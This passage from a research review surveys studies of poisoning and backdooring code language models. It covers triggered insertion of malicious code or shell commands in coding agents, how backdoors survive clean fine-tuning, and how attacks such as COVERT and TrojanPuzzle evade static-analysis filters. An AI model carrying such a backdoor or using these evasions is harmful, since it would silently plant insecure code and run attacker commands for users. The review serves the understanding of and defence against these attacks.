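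CoProtector has four ways to degrade a model. Two replace names in the code with random words, one at random and the other consistently throughout a function. A third swaps statements for ones from other functions, and the fourth reverses the meaning of a comment, for example by changing "save" to "delete". The researchers tested these on three small models, starting from 394,471 Java functions with comments. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples, consistent renaming lowered GPT-2's score for similarity to the reference code from 0.193 to 0.147. With one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones, a code-search model's score fell by between 1.1% and 7.3%, depending on the method.

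Xiao and colleagues object that three of the four methods produce code that almost never compiles, and that the fourth, which reverses comments, leaves misleading ones. In their tests, reversing comments also had no significant effect at any poison rate, and the other three methods had a noticeable effect only when the whole dataset was poisoned. Someone who took a partly poisoned dataset would therefore still have gained from it.

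The second criticism is more serious for a method of deterrence, because one developer controls only a tiny part of the world's public code. Sun and colleagues suggested that many developers cooperate, with a central body publishing extra poisoned repositories. The two papers' percentages are not equivalent, however. CoProtector adds poisoned samples to a clean dataset, so its "100%" means equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples, whereas FunPoison changes existing functions in place. CoProtector's broken code need not affect people who use a protected project, because the poisoned samples are in separate files and users are warned not to run them. But it makes the poison easier to remove, because anyone preparing training data can discard code that fails to compile.

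### Degrading a model and planting a backdoor

CoProtector can also plant a watermark, a harmless backdoor that lets a developer check whether someone's model has learned from protected code. The developer sends the model prompts with and without the trigger and compares how often the watermark appears. At poison rates of 0.1% and 1%, 500 prompts were enough to detect the watermark in every case.

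The watermark barely affected the three models' ordinary performance, which fell by an average of 0.8% with a tenth as many watermarked samples as clean ones. Watermarked samples link one distinctive feature to another, and a model can learn that link without changing its other behavior. The degrading samples have no such link and make names, statements or comments unreliable in general, so the damage can appear in any answer. This distinction was less clear at the highest poison rates, where GPT-2 began to write the watermark even without the trigger.

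FunPoison works as a deterrent only if the person training the model notices the damage, such as a drop in the pass rate from 31% to 20%. But an attacker planting a backdoor needs the pass rate to stay the same, so a good benchmark score is evidence against degradation but not against a backdoor.

### Unwanted code in answers that work

In an early experiment described in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned 520 of the 52,000 examples used to fine-tune Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters. The poisoned examples taught the model to include in its Python answers a harmless line of code that printed a short message. Its score on programming problems did not suffer.

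Two studies from 2024 repeated the idea with specialised code models and harmful additions. In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models on 16,393 Python requests and answers. In one experiment they poisoned 162 of the samples (1%), all answers to requests on one subject. The models then added unwanted code to between 75.5% and 86.7% of their answers to new requests on that subject, and to about 1% of other answers.

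The choice of subject made a large difference. When the researchers adapted the Alpaca experiment to target Python problems in general, using the same number of poisoned samples, CodeLlama added unwanted code to 70.2% of its answers, while the other two models did so in fewer than 6% of theirs.

The researchers checked whether the answers still worked using HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with tests. In the subject-based experiment, the poisoned models' pass rates stayed within about two points of the clean models' rates. But few HumanEval problems concern the chosen subject, so the poisoned models were mostly writing ordinary answers. A second experiment is more informative because it used an explicit trigger, which the researchers could attach to the HumanEval problems. It needed only 81 poisoned samples, a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

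| Model | Answers with unwanted code | Pass rate, clean model | Pass rate, poisoned model with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.3% | 41.5% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 81.7% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 76.9% | 44.1% | 40.3% |

For safety, the researchers disabled the unwanted part of each answer before running the tests. The pass rates therefore show that the rest of the answer still solved the problem, but not that the complete answer would have run properly. A language model decided which answers contained unwanted code, so the percentages of such answers depend partly on how accurately it classified them.

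Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, fine-tuned five models from the same three families on 17,997 Python samples. With 20% of the samples poisoned, most of the models added the unwanted code to every answer when the trigger was present, and none added it when the trigger was absent. On ordinary prompts, pass rates changed by −6.1 to +3.7 percentage points compared with fine-tuning on clean data.

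Pass rates on triggered prompts are harder to interpret because the trigger alone disrupted some clean models. The clean DeepSeek-Coder solved 57.3% of the problems without the trigger and 4.3% with it. After training on 20% poisoned data, it solved 58.5% with the trigger, probably because it had seen the trigger alongside correct solutions. In a separate test with 1% poisoned data, success ranged from zero for the smallest StarCoder2 model to 57.7% for DeepSeek-Coder, well below what Hossen and colleagues achieved at the same poisoning rate with a different trigger and different additions.

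### A marker line in Linux kernel code

In the most recent demonstration, in July 2026, Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE trained five openly available models to repair security flaws. The training also taught them to add one line that writes a harmless message to the system log if the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* covers Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Cohere's North-Mini-Code-1.0 and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. The prompt contained no secret word, and the models recognised the kernel from its file names and programming style.

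Each model was tested on 941 prompts, of which 613 contained kernel code. All five models added the marker to every kernel repair and to none of the others, and every repair was correct. Of the kernel prompts, 463 came from files that were absent from the training data, so the models had not simply memorised where the line belonged. But there were only four such files, and the two published examples are functions of a few lines, while real patches can be much longer. The models might also add the marker to other code on rare occasions, since zero cases in 328 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9% (3 ÷ 328, a standard rule of thumb).

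Unlike FunPoison's models, the models in this demonstration added a useless line to a function and still got the function right. The training data may explain the difference. The marker was always the same line, needed no new definitions, and appeared only in recognisable surroundings, while FunPoison's fragments varied and appeared in functions of every kind.

Mada controlled all of the fine-tuning and used LoRA to add the new behaviour to finished models, which is closer to tampering with weights than to planting samples in someone else's dataset. The marker appeared in 802 of the 2,500 training examples (32%), a far higher share than an outsider could expect to reach. The work is therefore strong evidence that a downloaded model can contain hidden behaviour of this kind, at a training cost of about $30, but only weak evidence of how easily code planted on the internet could produce it.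 AISLE sells security products for organisations that run their own models, so it has a commercial interest in the risk.

### The missing test of wrapper functions

No public study appears to have isolated the effect of the wrapper. A study could do so by training models on two sets of examples that differ only in whether the program makes a call directly or through a wrapper. With the harmless program above, half the models would learn from examples in which `average` calls `math.fsum` directly, and the other half from examples in which it calls the wrapper `total`. Any difference in what the models wrote would then be due to the wrapper.

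FunPoison's dead-branch ablation is the closest published experiment because it keeps the fragments the same and changes where they are placed. It shows that the arrangement of added code can matter as much as its content. But the fragments do nothing useful for the program, and none of them wraps a call the program needs.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a wrapper would be harder to teach than a direct call. A wrapper requires a definition as well as a call, and longer additions were less reliable in most of Wu and Sang's models. With 5% of the data poisoned, DeepSeek-Coder's success rate fell from 95.1% to 70.7% as the added code grew from 38 to 732 characters, although CodeLlama's stayed at 100%. A typical wrapper is only two or three lines long, so the extra difficulty might be too small to notice. Wrappers are also common in ordinary code, so a model that has already learned to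 write them may need little further teaching.

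## How much poison is needed and whether it survives later training

Someone who plants code on the internet cannot tell how much other material a developer will train on. If an attack's success depends on the poison rate, large training sets offer some protection, because the attacker must plant more samples to reach the same rate. If it depends instead on the number of poisoned samples, a few hundred files could be enough for a training set of any size. In both cases, the planted behaviour must also survive the further training that developers do before releasing the model.

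### When clean data competes with the poison

The earlier logging example shows why both views are plausible. If the number of files with `logger.warning` grows from 900 to 9,000 and the number with `logger.warn` stays at 100, the share of `warn` falls from 10% to 1.1%, and a model that matched these frequencies would write it about one-ninth as often. The share matters here because each new file has `logger.warning` after the same lines that precede `logger.warn` in the other files.

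If only the 100 files with `warn` carry one company's copyright notice, `warn` is always the right prediction below that notice, whether the training set contains 900 other files or 9 million. The other files may weaken the link between the notice and `warn`, but none is a counterexample to it. This suggests that the number of poisoned files should matter more when the attack uses a trigger that is rare in clean data, and their share of the training set should matter more when it uses no trigger. Consistent with this, most of the evidence that the number matters more comes from attacks with triggers.

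### 250 documents in training sets of different sizes

The strongest evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The largest model was therefore trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

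The payload was gibberish, which the researchers detected by measuring perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it rises as text becomes less predictable. The three-token example at the start, with a total loss of 1.02, has a perplexity of about 1.4. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

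The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The result was about the same even though the share differed by a factor of more than 20.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a different payload, a switch from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

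These payloads are simpler than most payloads in attacks on code models. Almost any random text counts as gibberish, but an altered library call must be a particular call in a suitable place. The researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more samples, and they did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later stages of realistic training.

Evidence on code is more limited, but it also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. When Aghakhani and colleagues halved the poison rate by adding clean files, their attack's success rate fell by much less than half. In experiments with an attack called Phantom Transfer, however, the share mattered more than the number.

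### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows a backdoor through the whole training process of agents, which are models that can act on a computer as well as write text. The researchers trained three models of Alibaba's Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each one on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison.

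The later training used only clean data. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a shell command, an instruction to the operating system, that would download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

The researchers tested two triggers. The common trigger was ordinary text that could turn up in a user's own request. The rare trigger was a string that normal text doesn't contain, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent would read it. They tested each trigger on about 1,000 new prompts and collected 32 answers per prompt. The table shows the results after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

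| Model size | Common trigger, at least one of 32 answers | Common trigger, single answer | Rare trigger, at least one of 32 answers | Rare trigger, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The clean training barely weakened the common-trigger backdoor in the largest model. Measured over 32 answers, its success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was only 30.2% right after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format of the test conversations. Results varied widely between runs, ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs of the middle-sized model with the common trigger.

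The content of the poisoned documents also mattered a lot. With a different kind of document at the same 0.1% rate, the largest model's success over 32 answers was 3.2% for the common trigger and zero for the rare one. So neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents is enough to predict whether an attack will work.

The control tests make it very likely that the poison caused the behaviour. Hu and colleagues put models of the same three sizes through the same process without poison, and none wrote the command, even when the prompt contained a trigger. After the later training, the poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without a trigger. Their general ability was unaffected. At the largest size, the poisoned model averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model.

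### One attempt or thirty-two

The figures for 32 answers are higher because they count prompts with at least one success instead of single answers. If every attempt had the same chance p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.927 with n = 32 gives p ≈ 7.9%, but the measured single-answer rate was 50.9%, more than six times as high.

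The formula fails because some prompts are far more likely than others to produce the payload. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance per attempt, almost none would go 32 attempts without a success, yet 7.3% did. The results would fit if, for example, half the prompts had a 96% chance and the other half had a 6% chance. The average would then be 51%, and about 93% of prompts would produce the payload at least once in 32 attempts.

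The rare trigger shows the same effect. The model produced the payload in 1.8% of single answers. If all prompts were equally likely to produce it, 44% of them would have done so at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Most of the successes came from a small group of prompts, which produced the payload in about 17% of their answers (1.8 ÷ 10.5).

The risk from a deployed agent also depends on whether the 32 attempts repeat one request or come from separate tasks. An agent with a 1.8% rate that encountered the rare trigger in 32 randomly chosen tasks would have about a 44% chance of writing the command at least once, because the average rate applies when the tasks vary. Both figures therefore belong in a risk assessment, and a success rate over many attempts is a poor guide to what a single user would see.

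### Why 250 documents were not enough for the agents

The agent experiments seem at first to contradict the finding about 250 documents. Hu and colleagues tried that number in five runs covering all three model sizes, and the attack never worked. Their main experiments used about 500,000.

Document length explains part of the gap. The documents in the agent experiments averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish study. The run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison. In that run, the 4-billion-parameter model had a very weak backdoor. It wrote the command at least once in 32 answers for 1.4% of the prompts with the rare trigger, and in 0.07% of individual answers.

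The more important difference is probably the task. The gibberish models had to produce random text, and the researchers tested them without further training. After three stages of clean training, the agents had to reproduce an exact command in a conversation format that none of the poisoned documents used.

The low-dose runs don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this harder task. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack's success over 32 answers was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The training sets contained 15 billion, 40 billion and 100 billion tokens, so the poison rate fell from 0.07% to 0.01% as model size increased. Neither the rate nor the model size explains why the attack succeeded so much more often on the middle model. Each figure comes from one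 run, and chance differences between runs were large even in the main experiments.

### From a shell command to a library call

Like a shell command, an altered library call can be short, and its important part, such as a function name or a setting, can be the same every time. If a model can keep a memorised command through clean training, it could plausibly keep a memorised call too.

But unlike the command, a library call has to fit the surrounding program, with the right variables in the right place. A helper function also needs a matching definition. An attack without a trigger would also have to compete with all the correct calls in the clean data. Hu and colleagues note that their experiments do not cover vulnerable code tailored to each project.

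Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, show that a model can learn to write such code, although under conditions much more favourable to the attacker. In their scenario, the attacker fine-tunes an open code model and publishes it for others to download. The trigger is the formatting style of the programmer's code. The researchers poisoned separate copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, each with one of five types of security flaw, and asked them to complete real Python programs in which that flaw could occur. They used the static-analysis tool CodeQL to determine which completions were vulnerable. The table also gives the scores on HumanEval and MBPP, the two sets of programming problems.

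| Type of flaw | Vulnerable with trigger | Vulnerable without trigger | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.0–4.2% | 0.0–5.2% | 85.4% | 90.5% |
| Unchecked input | 90.9% | 5.8% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Unsafe file paths | 64.8% | 5.4% | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| Unsafe system commands | 80.9% | 3.6% | 79.9% | 80.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 82.9% | 83.9% |
| Unsafe database queries | 35.3% | 1.1% | 73.8% | 82.0% |

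The trigger made a large difference for every type of flaw. On 1,000 randomly selected programs, which often gave less opportunity for the flaw, success rates ranged from 1.0% for database queries to 83.2% for cross-site scripting.

In the paper's results, the model that leaves input unchecked lost 5.4 percentage points on HumanEval and 6.9 on MBPP, although the abstract gives its loss in benchmark performance as less than 5%. The database model lost 11.6 points on HumanEval. Someone who compared the poisoned models with the original could notice these losses, but might attribute them to ordinary fine-tuning.

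CodeQL also helped select the vulnerable training examples, so the success rates partly measure how well the models learned to produce code that CodeQL flags as vulnerable. Any false alarms would count as successes, and flaws that CodeQL cannot detect would not be counted.

The experiment doesn't show how few samples would be enough, because the attacker in this scenario has no reason to limit the number. The training sets contained between 13,638 and 32,706 samples, about half of them poisoned. The smallest set, which dealt with database queries, produced the lowest success rate, and the largest set produced the highest. Tran and colleagues attribute the low rate to the original model's safety training, but the smaller number of samples could also have contributed.

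### Whether later training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, brought attention to whether backdoors survive later training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave a later one. Safety training, including reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not remove the behaviour, which was more persistent in larger models. Because the researchers controlled the training, the work showed that a backdoor could survive, but not that an outsider could plant one through public data.

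Later studies found that clean training can weaken a backdoor considerably. In the gibberish study, the language-switching backdoor in Pythia faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. The speed depended on how the poison had been distributed, even though the backdoor's success rate had been close to 100% in every case before the clean training. A high success rate immediately after poisoning therefore does not reliably predict how long a backdoor will last.

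Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They started with three Qwen code models that already contained a backdoor, which made the models write a command that sent private data to the attacker. They then trained the models on clean software-repair tasks, as a developer might. The table shows how often the models wrote the command in 100 tests with the trigger.

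| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. One percentage point here equals one test. In a second set of tests, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate doubled from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues do not know why, or whether the increase would happen again.

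Reinforcement learning on clean tasks never penalises the model for writing the payload, because those tasks never contain the trigger. This can't fully explain why the backdoor survives, since the fine-tuning tasks didn't contain the trigger either, and they weakened the backdoor a great deal. A fuller explanation would have to account for how much, and in what way, each kind of training changes the model's parameters.

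Even a rate of 7% can be serious for an agent that does many tasks. If the agent encountered the trigger in 32 separate tasks and had a 7% chance of writing the command each time, it would have about a 90% chance of writing it at least once.

An attacker who controls the model before its release can also prepare it to make the backdoor more durable, which someone who can only publish poisoned code cannot do. With this preparation, the 7-billion-parameter model still wrote the command in 74% of tests after clean fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% at both points without it. The corresponding final rates were 22% for the smallest model and 36% for the largest.

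The poisoned models did not always perform well enough to pass for the originals. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, the original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7%, while the backdoored version solved only 6.7% even before the clean training. A developer who ran the benchmark would probably reject it. The two smaller models solved none of the problems before poisoning, so the benchmark could not show whether poisoning had made them worse.

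Clean fine-tuning had much less effect on the vulnerable-code backdoors in *Poison with Style*. The researchers fine-tuned poisoned versions of a smaller model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, on 8,000 secure programs and tested them on generated code. The attack success rate for unchecked input was 97.6% before fine-tuning and 97.8% afterwards. The largest reduction was for database queries, from 72.4% to 60.2%. For unsafe system commands, fine-tuning also increased vulnerable completions without the trigger from 22.3% to 41.6%.

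The difference from the agent results could have several causes. The vulnerable-code models had learned from many more poisoned samples than the 2,345 used for the agents, and the two studies also used different clean data, training settings and payloads. Together they show that clean fine-tuning does not reliably remove poisoning from a downloaded code model, but they don't show which of these conditions made it fail.

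Companies now treat poisoned coding agents as a practical security problem. *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 12 November 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the post, tested poisoned checkpoints in three current coding tools. The attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of cases. Poisoned fine-tuning alone made the models worse at programming, but reinforcement learning restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor. Some of the finished models scored higher on standard tests than the clean ones, which would give people a reason to choose them. As in the other checkpoint attacks, the attacker controlled both the training data and the training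 method.

### Why the studies disagree about model size

Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, so they might also learn more quickly from poisoned examples. To test this, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, 2024). Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. Because every set was the same size, the study cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their proportion.

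One of the three datasets came from *Sleeper Agents* and trained the models to write web applications with a cross-site scripting flaw when the prompt gave a certain year. The second trained them to answer harmful requests, and the third to express political bias. Larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour in all three cases, but the trend for code was not statistically significant. Its p-value after five passes through the data was 0.129, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 13% of the time if model size had no effect.

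In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger versions appeared to learn less from the poison. The pattern was clear for harmful requests and political bias but not for code. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, which would make the larger ones look resistant by comparison. Without Gemma 2, the code trend across the remaining models became significant from the second pass onward. But the researchers excluded Gemma 2 after seeing its results, so this is weaker evidence than the original analysis.

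Of the four OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned at these doses, only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor even moderately well, and only at the 2% rate. GPT-4o mini is not the largest of the four, so this result doesn't fit a simple rule that bigger models are more vulnerable.

Other studies appear to give different answers partly because they varied different things:

| Study | What changed with model size | Result for larger models |
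|---|---|---|
| The gibberish study | Clean data grew, poison count stayed the same | About equally vulnerable |
| Hu and colleagues | Clean data and poison stayed the same | More vulnerable in the main experiments |
| Bowen and colleagues | Clean data and poison stayed the same | More vulnerable on average, but unclear for code |
| Zhan and colleagues | Clean training after a backdoor that worked every time | No steady trend in survival |

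The gibberish result is compatible with larger models being easier to poison. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents were enough to poison it. If the extra clean text made the backdoor harder to learn, the larger model must have learned more from each poisoned document to compensate. Gibberish is also such an easy payload that every model learned it, so the result could hide differences that would appear with a harder task.

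The survival results are hard to compare by model size because the models also differ in design. The 30-billion-parameter model is from a newer generation than the other two and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. After fine-tuning, its rate was 7%, close to the 8% of the 3-billion-parameter model, but with only one model of each size, this could easily be a coincidence.

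## Filters that inspect the code itself

A developer can check each sample before training and remove any that look wrong. The common checks test for different defects, and a poisoned sample may have none of them.

| Check | What goes in | What it flags | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A file's source, history and hash | Unknown publishers, files changed since publication | Bad code from a source that seems trustworthy |
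| Duplicate detection | A file and the rest of the dataset | Copies and near-copies | Poisoned samples that differ from one another |
| Parsing or compiling | The code | Code that breaks the language's rules | Flaws in valid programs |
| Unit tests | The code and a set of tests | Wrong results | Flaws that don't affect the tested results |
| Static analysis | The code and a set of rules | Known insecure patterns | Flaws that no rule describes or recognises |
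| Text search for known bad calls | The whole file, including comments | Exact matches with a list | Unlisted or incomplete calls |
| Comment removal | The whole file | Nothing, as it simply deletes every comment | Anything in the code itself |
| Review by a language model | The code and a question about it | Whatever the model judges suspicious | Flaws outside the question or beyond the model's ability |

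### An unneeded helper function

Suppose the completion in a training sample is this version of the earlier averaging program, with one helper function that it doesn't need:

```python
import math

def drop_missing(readings):
    return [r for r in readings if r is not None]

def copy_values(values):
    return list(values)

def average(readings):
    kept = copy_values(drop_missing(readings))
    return math.fsum(kept) / len(kept)
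```

The helper function `copy_values` only copies a list, and `average` would return the same result without it. Most of the checks don't detect it. The program still parses and passes the same unit test, a text search finds no dangerous calls, and there are no comments to remove. The helper has little effect on provenance and duplicate checks, which depend on where the sample came from and how many copies exist.

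Security rules don't flag copying a list either, because they typically look for a dangerous function, a weak setting or unchecked user input that reaches a sensitive call. Tools that look for unused functions don't flag `copy_values`, because `average` calls it.

A human or language-model reviewer is the most likely to notice the helper, but this depends on what the reviewer is asked. The program has no security flaw, so a reviewer asked to look for one should find nothing. If asked whether every function is needed, the reviewer would probably point to `copy_values`, but would also flag a lot of ordinary code, because honest programmers write unnecessary helpers too.

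The FunPoison experiments had a similar outcome on a larger scale. Xiao and colleagues ran 33 CodeQL rules on 984 programs and got the same results for the clean and poisoned versions. The slight slowdown from poisoning would also be hard to detect, because running times already varied by about 8%.

Cleaning the code didn't help much. Models trained on automatically reformatted samples still did worse than before fine-tuning. When Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite 500 poisoned samples, its accuracy was 6%, compared with 96% for samples in which CoProtector had only renamed identifiers. They also trained a classifier to recognise FunPoison's additions, but it flagged every clean sample as poisoned.

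### How much static analysis catches

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the static-analysis rules for 247 vulnerabilities into three groups by how they work. String matching looks for particular text, such as the name of an outdated function. Constant analysis checks fixed values, such as the length of an encryption key. Dataflow analysis follows a value through the program, for example from a web form to a database query.

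The tool also has to suit the data. Semgrep, a free tool that matches patterns in source code, can check a short fragment without the rest of the program. CodeQL often needs more of the program than many training samples include.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) measured how well Semgrep works as a filter. The study used an enlarged version of the Python dataset from Cotroneo and colleagues' triggerless attack, with 1,200 training samples in each test.

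| Poisoned samples | Caught | Missed | Clean samples flagged | Share of flagged samples that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 91 | – |
| 60 (5%) | 35 | 25 | 80 | 30% |
| 120 (10%) | 73 | 47 | 62 | 54% |
| 240 (20%) | 149 | 91 | 38 | 80% |

Semgrep's recall stayed close to 60% throughout. It still did better than the study's two other methods, which look for unusual patterns inside a trained model, and Improta recommends it as a first stage of defence.

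Static analysis is also of little use when the payload isn't a security flaw. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model so that it recommends the company's own libraries instead of a rival's. Each library call would be valid and safe, so no security rule would apply.

### Poison hidden in comments

Aghakhani and colleagues' COVERT attack puts the poisoned code in comments or docstrings (descriptive text in Python code), which static-analysis tools usually ignore but models still learn from. They tested it on the same four cases as plain replacement, at the same poison rate. The table also covers TrojanPuzzle, another attack from the same paper. Its figures are the share of prompts where at least one of ten completions contained the payload.

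| Attack | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | CodeGen, 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| COVERT | 41.3% | 34.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The smaller model wrote the same insecure code for an average of 3.8% of prompts before fine-tuning, so the poison accounts for most of the effect. COVERT, which hides the insecure code in comments, was almost as successful as plain replacement.

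Later tests by Yan and colleagues suggest that using COVERT can reduce the attack's success by more than this. They repeated the Flask case with an explicit trigger and checked the model after each of three passes through the data. COVERT succeeded on 7 to 11 of 40 prompts, compared with 21 or 22 for plain replacement. The gap was smaller in another case, where a server accepts connections from every network. There, COVERT succeeded on 22 to 29 prompts and plain replacement on 27 to 33.

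A static-analysis filter is unreliable if it skips text that the model will learn from. Developers can add a text search of the whole file, which Aghakhani and colleagues say would stop both plain replacement and COVERT if the developers know which calls to look for. Developers can also remove comments and docstrings before training, which works even if nobody knows the payload.

### Calls with a missing piece

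A text search can fail if the complete call never appears in the training data. TrojanPuzzle leaves out part of the payload, and the model learns to fill it in from the prompt. This is harder to learn, and the success rate was about half that of the other two attacks. With 50 completions per prompt instead of ten, the rate rose to 38.5% for the smaller model. Doubling the clean data only lowered the ten-completion rate from 20.4% to 20.0%.

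TrojanPuzzle works only if the prompt already contains the missing piece of the payload. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) removed this restriction in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* by teaching the model to work out the missing piece from other text in the prompt. They tested six kinds of insecure code on CodeGen models of three sizes, at a 2% poison rate. The table shows the share of single completions that contained the payload, first without the trigger and then with it.

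| Insecure code | 350 million parameters | 2 billion parameters | 6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe file paths | 7% → 64% | 7% → 77% | 6% → 73% |
| Unsafe YAML loading | 5% → 41% | 3% → 14% | 1% → 12% |
| Weak encryption mode | 5% → 57% | 9% → 69% | 12% → 13% |
| Unchecked certificates | 5% → 17% | 4% → 15% | 11% → 22% |
| Weak password hashing | 1% → 1% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
| Cross-site scripting in Flask | 1% → 1% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% |

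The attack was reliable only for unsafe file paths. Flask was again among the hardest cases.

Rubel and colleagues then ran Semgrep on sets of 3,200 files, 2,800 of them poisoned. They wrote their own rules for flaws the standard ones didn't cover, so every flaw had a matching rule. With plain replacement, Semgrep flagged between 1,120 and 2,810 files per set. With calls that had a missing piece, it flagged none in five of the seven sets and 80 files in each of the other two, all copies of one program that already contained code the rule matched.

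Even a rule written for the right vulnerability can therefore miss the attack if the defender applies it only to training data. The attack works only if the model's suggestion includes the code missing from the poisoned samples, so a developer can run the same rules on the model's output. In Yan and colleagues' tests, this caught every insecure suggestion produced by plain replacement, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle. It should also work against Rubel and colleagues' attack, because the completed call is an ordinary insecure call.

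Filters could also check that every function a sample calls exists. Rubel and colleagues note that Python code can pass static checks even when some of its names are undefined. But they didn't test such a check, and they expect their attack to work in compiled languages with only slight changes. The check could also wrongly flag code written for older versions of a library.

Removing near-duplicates looks promising because both research groups made many poisoned samples from a few original programs. Rubel and colleagues tested whether their attacks depended on this by repeating them on the smallest model with more varied samples:

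| Attack and insecure code | With near-duplicates | Without near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| TrojanPuzzle type, unsafe file paths | 66% | 64% |
| TrojanPuzzle type, weak password hashing | 68% | 54% |
| New attack, unsafe file paths | 64% | 46% |
| New attack, unsafe YAML loading | 41% | 22% |
| New attack, weak encryption mode | 57% | 57% |
| New attack, unchecked certificates | 17% | 7% |

Attack success fell in most cases but often remained high. The researchers suspect that some of the drop came from the varied samples being less natural rather than from the lack of copies. Removing duplicates is still worthwhile because it forces an attacker to prepare more material, but it won't stop these attacks by itself.

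A filter that catches only some of the poison can still be useful. In the TrojanPuzzle type of attack on file paths, the trigger raised the share of insecure completions from 7% to 64% at a poison rate of 1%, but only from 12% to 13% at a rate of 0.2%. A filter that removed four-fifths of the poison in the first case might therefore have defeated the attack. The same reduction would have been less effective against the weak password hashing attack, which still succeeded 32% of the time with the trigger at the lower rate.

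### Disguised code and language-model reviewers

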